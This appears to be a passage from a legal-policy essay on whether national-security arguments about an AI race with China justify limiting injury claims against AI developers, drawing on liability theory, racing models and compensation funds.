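| What it does | Tests | Skips | Skips |
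| Who bears the expected harm | The developer, $100 million | Injured people, $200 million | Taxpayers, $200 million |

Under full liability, the developer pays for harm whether or not it was careless. It does the testing and ignores what the delay costs security. Testing is the right choice if that cost is $30 million and the wrong one if it is $90 million. So even in this simple example, full liability can lead to the excessive caution that supporters of limits worry about.

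Immunity corrects that mistake but creates a worse one. The developer now skips the testing even when the delay would not harm security, and the people it injures bear the losses.

An unconditional indemnity leads to the same choice and the same risk of harm, but taxpayers cover the loss. That is fairer, since the public gets the security benefit. The government also then bears both the damages and the security loss, so it has a good reason to compare them. It could offer the indemnity only to a developer that does the testing, and waive that condition when it thinks a delay would cost more than $60 million.

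Another solution is to keep full liability and pay for speed separately. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, recommends subsidies for AI development that benefits the public. If a month's delay would do $90 million of harm to national security, the Pentagon could offer the developer $90 million to deliver on time. Skipping the testing would then cost the developer $200 million − $90 million = $110 million, which is less than the $140 million cost of testing, so it would skip. If the delay would do only $30 million of harm, the Pentagon would offer $30 million. Skipping would then cost $170 million, so the developer would test. The developer makes the right choice in both cases, and anyone it injures can still claim compensation.

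Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy wouldn't change a developer's particular decisions, and that a legislature is unlikely to design a precise subsidy for every use of a model. This is a good objection when the use is answering medical questions from millions of people. It is weaker for defence, because the Pentagon is a single buyer with a large budget and can write a bonus for early delivery into a contract.

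As a compromise, courts could count the security cost of delay when deciding whether a developer was negligent. Suppose testing costs $40 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm. A developer that skipped it would ordinarily be negligent. But if the testing also caused a delay that cost $90 million in security, its total cost would be $130 million, and skipping it would be reasonable. An English appeal court used similar reasoning in *Daborn v Bath Tramways* (1946). The driver of a left-hand-drive ambulance in wartime could not signal properly to the traffic behind her. The judges held that she was not negligent, partly because the country had needed every vehicle it could get.

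A court can take account of a proven security need without any new immunity, though an injured person who loses on that ground receives nothing. The court also needs a rough estimate of the security cost of delay. If officials can say only that it is somewhere between nothing and $1 billion, the court cannot decide the case by comparing costs, and the result depends on which side has the burden of proof.

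### Stopping an activity or making it pay

A judge can also protect a security interest by letting an activity continue and making the company pay for the harm. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) is the classic account of this choice. Under a property rule, anyone who wants to take a person's right must buy it at a price that person accepts. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy the right but must then pay a price that a court or official sets. An inalienability rule forbids selling the right at all.

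They applied the first two rules to pollution and found four possible outcomes:

1. The neighbours can stop the polluter, which must buy their consent if it wants to continue.
2. The polluter can continue but must pay the neighbours damages.
3. The polluter can continue without paying, and the neighbours would have to pay it to stop.
4. The neighbours can stop the polluter but must compensate it for its loss.

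The first outcome, an injunction, has the weakness that one person can block an arrangement that would benefit everyone. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town that wants to turn 1,000 plots of land into a park. Each owner values a plot at $8,000, or $8 million in total, and the town's residents value the park at $10 million. Both groups could gain from a sale, but the town won't get its park if enough owners hold out for more than $10,000 each. A polluter with thousands of neighbours has the same problem, so courts often prefer damages.

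A New York court made that choice in *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970). Neighbours had sued a cement plant over dirt, smoke and vibration, and the court decided that closing a plant worth more than $45 million would be disproportionate to their losses. It let the plant keep operating if the company paid the neighbours permanent damages, which a lower court had put at $185,000.

A security need may be a good reason to refuse an injunction, the remedy at issue in the Navy's sonar case, *Winter v. NRDC*, but it is a poor reason to refuse damages. Without an injunction, a data centre that the country needs can keep running whether or not its owner compensates the neighbours. When the government needs a farm for an air base, it can take the land, but the Constitution requires it to pay the owner. The Supreme Court said in a 1960 case about unpaid shipbuilding suppliers that a few people should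 not have to bear burdens that in fairness belong to the whole public. That rule restrains the government, not private polluters, but the same reasoning applies to a legislature considering whether to take away the neighbours' claims.

One complication is that damages can be large enough to stop a company, just as an injunction would. Even then, the injured people need not lose everything, because bankruptcy law often lets a business keep operating while it deals with its debts, and the government could lend money or promise an indemnity. Another complication is that money does not replace a life, so the greater the danger of death, the more evidence of a security need a judge should require before letting the activity continue.

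Calabresi and Melamed also explain why the law doesn't always let people take first and pay later. A careful driver can't negotiate with a pedestrian before an accident, because neither knows they will meet. A thief could have offered to buy the goods, so the law punishes theft instead of just charging the thief for them. By the same reasoning, a developer that downloads a pirated copy of a book it could have bought has a weaker case for paying only the ordinary price than one that harms a stranger by accident.

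The choice of rule also determines who ends up richer. In the article's main example, a factory that employs poor workers pollutes a wealthy part of town, so an injunction might eliminate the workers' jobs. In Southaven, where xAI runs its turbines, most of the wealth is on the polluter's side. Denying residents any claim would make people such as a nurse in a rented home contribute more to national defence than people who live further away.

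### How racing affects safety

So far, speed has appeared only as a benefit to security. Racing can also make a disaster more likely, which reduces the value of speed. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of this effect. It has four main quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams racing to build the first powerful AI.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. A high *μ* means that skill matters more than taking risks.
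- *s* is the safety level the team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. At 1, it thinks another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest score wins, and the chance of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster.

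Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*. Winning instead of another team is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added risk for nothing. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

(*s* × *e*) ÷ *μ* = 1 ÷ *n*, so *s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

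If the formula gives a safety level above 1, the teams choose complete safety. With five teams, a *μ* of 2 and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

The equations give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
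| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always increases the danger, and adding teams usually does. Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities also increases it, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a competitor is close behind, has more reason to take a risk. But extra teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that didn't need to take risks.

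The result most relevant to the law is that when every team knows every team's capability, the strongest team wins but can be only as careful as its lead allows. It sets *s* at its lead divided by *e*. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it. A lead is therefore valuable partly because it lets the leader take more precautions.

In this model, American safety rules can reduce the risk or increase it, depending on how strict they are. Suppose an American team leads by 0.5 and its Chinese competitor takes no precautions. If American law requires a safety level of 0.3, the American team still wins and is safer than it might otherwise have been. If the law requires 0.6, the Chinese team wins, and disaster is certain. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes the same fear, that if only the United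 States slows down, the risk will come from Chinese AI systems instead. The model supports that fear only for rules that set American developers back by more than their lead. While that lead is several months, rules that delay them by days or weeks probably would not.

Armstrong and colleagues describe their model as a simplification, and it leaves out much that matters here. It assumes that one team wins everything, that precautions always slow a team down, and that nobody copies the leader. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster in this model hurts every competitor equally. But when a product causes an ordinary injury, such as a chatbot harming a child, the developer's competitors lose nothing, and neither does the developer unless someone can sue it. The model's percentages also can't serve as forecasts, since nobody knows how to measure enmity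 between two laboratories.

Later work changes some of the conclusions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams' behaviour depends on how many steps remain before the goal and how much faster unsafe teams can work. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a country close behind a bitter enemy may gamble on a risky technology, and that the shared risk can fall if the trailing country catches up. A small lead over a hostile competitor may therefore be more dangerous than no lead. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the prospect of an enormous catastrophe may not deter countries that fear coming second.

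Several authors conclude that racing would be a mistake even for a country acting only in its own interest. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would give one side a decisive military advantage, a race to build it could provoke a war or end with nobody in control of the AI. They think each country would prefer that neither raced, if it could trust the other not to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that when one country races, its rival becomes more likely to race too. If these arguments are right, a delay could sometimes make the country safer, and the security cost in the worked example would be negative.

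That view is far from universal. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could improve stability. One of the collection's main disagreements is whether the uncertain period before very capable AI arrives is more dangerous than the race itself.

### The dangers of race rhetoric

Talking about a race can do harm even if the race is not real. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separate the risks of a race narrative from those of an actual race. They warn that companies and governments may cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict may become more likely. They also look for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage countries to cooperate.

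Talking about an AI race can create one. Arbel and Tokson compare this with the security dilemma in international relations, in which one country arms to defend itself, its rival sees a threat and arms too, and both end up less safe. When a government tells a court that it must win a race with China, the statement is public and Chinese officials can read it.

Mistaken beliefs about a rival have driven arms races before. In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles, so they built more of their own to close the "missile gap". The Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* recounts that the United States was actually ahead. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) gives the similar example of scientists who supported work on the atomic bomb because they thought they were racing Nazi Germany, and later regretted it. It warns that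 software may be harder to verify than traditional weapons, which would make such mistakes more likely with AI.

These examples are good evidence that governments can misjudge a competitor, but they don't prove that one is doing so now. The Soviet Union really was building missiles. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a stronger claim, that the US–China race began as a fiction and the actual race is mostly among American companies. That goes too far for 2026, because some Chinese companies are ambitious and close behind. Still, much of the pressure to hurry comes from competitors that American law can reach.

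The rhetoric could also lead officials to accept more danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they might tolerate a greater than 10% risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Officials who accept that risk to avoid losing the race are unlikely to think that claims for damages should be allowed to slow AI development.

### Deciding before anyone hears the facts

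Critics object more basically that officials and companies use the race argument to avoid weighing competing interests. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country can gain security by dismantling safety oversight. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote, in an essay that Transformer quotes, that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". If a judge accepted that as a reason to dismiss a lawsuit, the details of the lawsuit would hardly matter, because no single injury could be as bad as Chinese domination. It is more useful to compare the injury with the small change in security that the lawsuit would cause.

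A limit on legal claims that is justified by a race may also never end. A wartime restriction can end when the war ends, but the competition that Arbel and Tokson describe has no endpoint. Officials can say that the United States must protect its lead if it is ahead, or catch up if it is behind, so injured people could wait indefinitely to regain their rights.

The evidence is also hard to check. Officials may have good reasons to keep military assessments secret, but then an injured person can't challenge them, and a judge may lack the expertise to evaluate them. Combining secrecy with immunity is especially troubling because the company's conduct may also stay hidden.

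Lawsuits often uncover conduct that regulators have missed. After Brooke Melton died in a car crash in Georgia in 2010, her parents sued General Motors, and an engineer working for their lawyer found that the company had changed its ignition switch without changing the part number. In 2014 General Motors recalled 2.6 million cars over the defect, which it eventually linked to 124 deaths. If the law had barred the parents' claim, the company might have kept the defect hidden for longer. Ramakrishnan notes that negligence suits are particularly good at producing such evidence, because the injured person has to investigate what the company knew and which precautions it rejected.

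He also identifies a serious cost of liability. It may discourage a developer from investigating new dangers, because an investigation creates documents that a lawyer can later use against the developer. This is a strong reason to require testing by law and let outside experts check it, but a much weaker reason to grant immunity, since an immune developer also has little legal reason to look for dangers.

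Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who supported the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, thinks the norms of AI are too new for courts to apply existing injury law. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) replies that federal preemption could leave a "regulatory vacuum". Frazier is right that early verdicts may be inconsistent. But courts work out what counts as reasonable care partly by deciding cases, and Congress would halt that process by blocking the cases.

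Still, barring claims in advance can be fair. In the early twentieth century, American states replaced most workers' right to sue their employers for negligence with workers' compensation. An injured worker usually gets less than a jury might award but doesn't have to prove fault. Most people accept this because the worker gets something in return.

### When a legislature could fairly limit claims

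Congress is better placed than a judge to make this kind of exchange. It can hold hearings, examine secret evidence in committee and raise taxes. Calabresi and Melamed thought political bodies could handle widely shared benefits better than courts, because a judge in a private lawsuit can't easily work out how much each member of the public gained and charge them for it.

Before limiting legal claims, Congress should require evidence that a particular kind of claim delays particular defence work, and by how much. The company and the military agency that buys its models both have an interest in the answer, so someone independent of both should check the evidence. An official could review secret evidence and publish as much of the conclusion as possible. If nobody can show that damages suits cause a delay, Congress has no security reason to limit them.

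Any limit should cover only the company's defence work. *Boyle*, which protects only designs the government approved, is a good model. Congress should also choose the mildest limit that solves the problem. If the danger is that a court might order a military system shut down, Congress could restrict injunctions but still allow damages.

If Congress does remove damages claims, the people who lose them need another source of money. In 1986 Congress created a fund for people injured by vaccines, after lawsuits had driven most manufacturers out of the American market for some childhood vaccines. The fund is now financed by a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents. Injured people must apply to it before suing a manufacturer, but don't have to prove carelessness. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor whom Ramakrishnan cites, credits this protection for manufacturers with reviving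 vaccine research. The fund has paid more than $5 billion, though its $250,000 limit for pain and suffering has not risen since the 1980s.

Setting up a compensation fund doesn't guarantee that injured people will be paid, however. A 2005 law gives much broader immunity to companies that supply medicines and vaccines in a public health emergency, with a separate fund for serious injuries. By mid-2025 that fund had received more than 13,000 claims over Covid-19 products and paid only a few dozen. A fair scheme for AI would need deadlines, a right of appeal and enough money.

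AI would also be harder to cover than vaccines. Doctors can list the injuries a vaccine is known to cause, but a general-purpose AI model might give bad medical advice, help a criminal or shut down a hospital's computers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) compares vaccine, nuclear, financial and environmental schemes and identifies strict liability and pooled compensation as useful principles, but finds limits on how well they transfer to AI. A fund would probably work best for a defined military use or kind of disaster, with ordinary claims continuing for everything else.

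The scheme must also give companies a reason to be careful. If taxpayers paid every claim, the developer in the worked example would skip its month of testing. Congress could require developers with worse safety records to contribute more, and withdraw protection from any company that hid a known danger.

If legal claims were limited, something would have to replace the investigations that lawsuits produce. One model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. Injured people can't use the board's conclusions about the cause of a crash as evidence in a damages suit, but they can use its investigators' factual findings. The restriction makes it easier for companies to cooperate. A similar body for AI accidents could reduce the fear Ramakrishnan describes of documenting danger.

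Finally, the limit should expire after a few years unless Congress votes to renew it on fresh evidence. Expiry dates can become a formality. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 for ten years and has extended it repeatedly, most recently until 2065. A better rule would make the limit end automatically if officials failed to publish the evidence for keeping it, including how many people had lost claims and how many of them had received any money.
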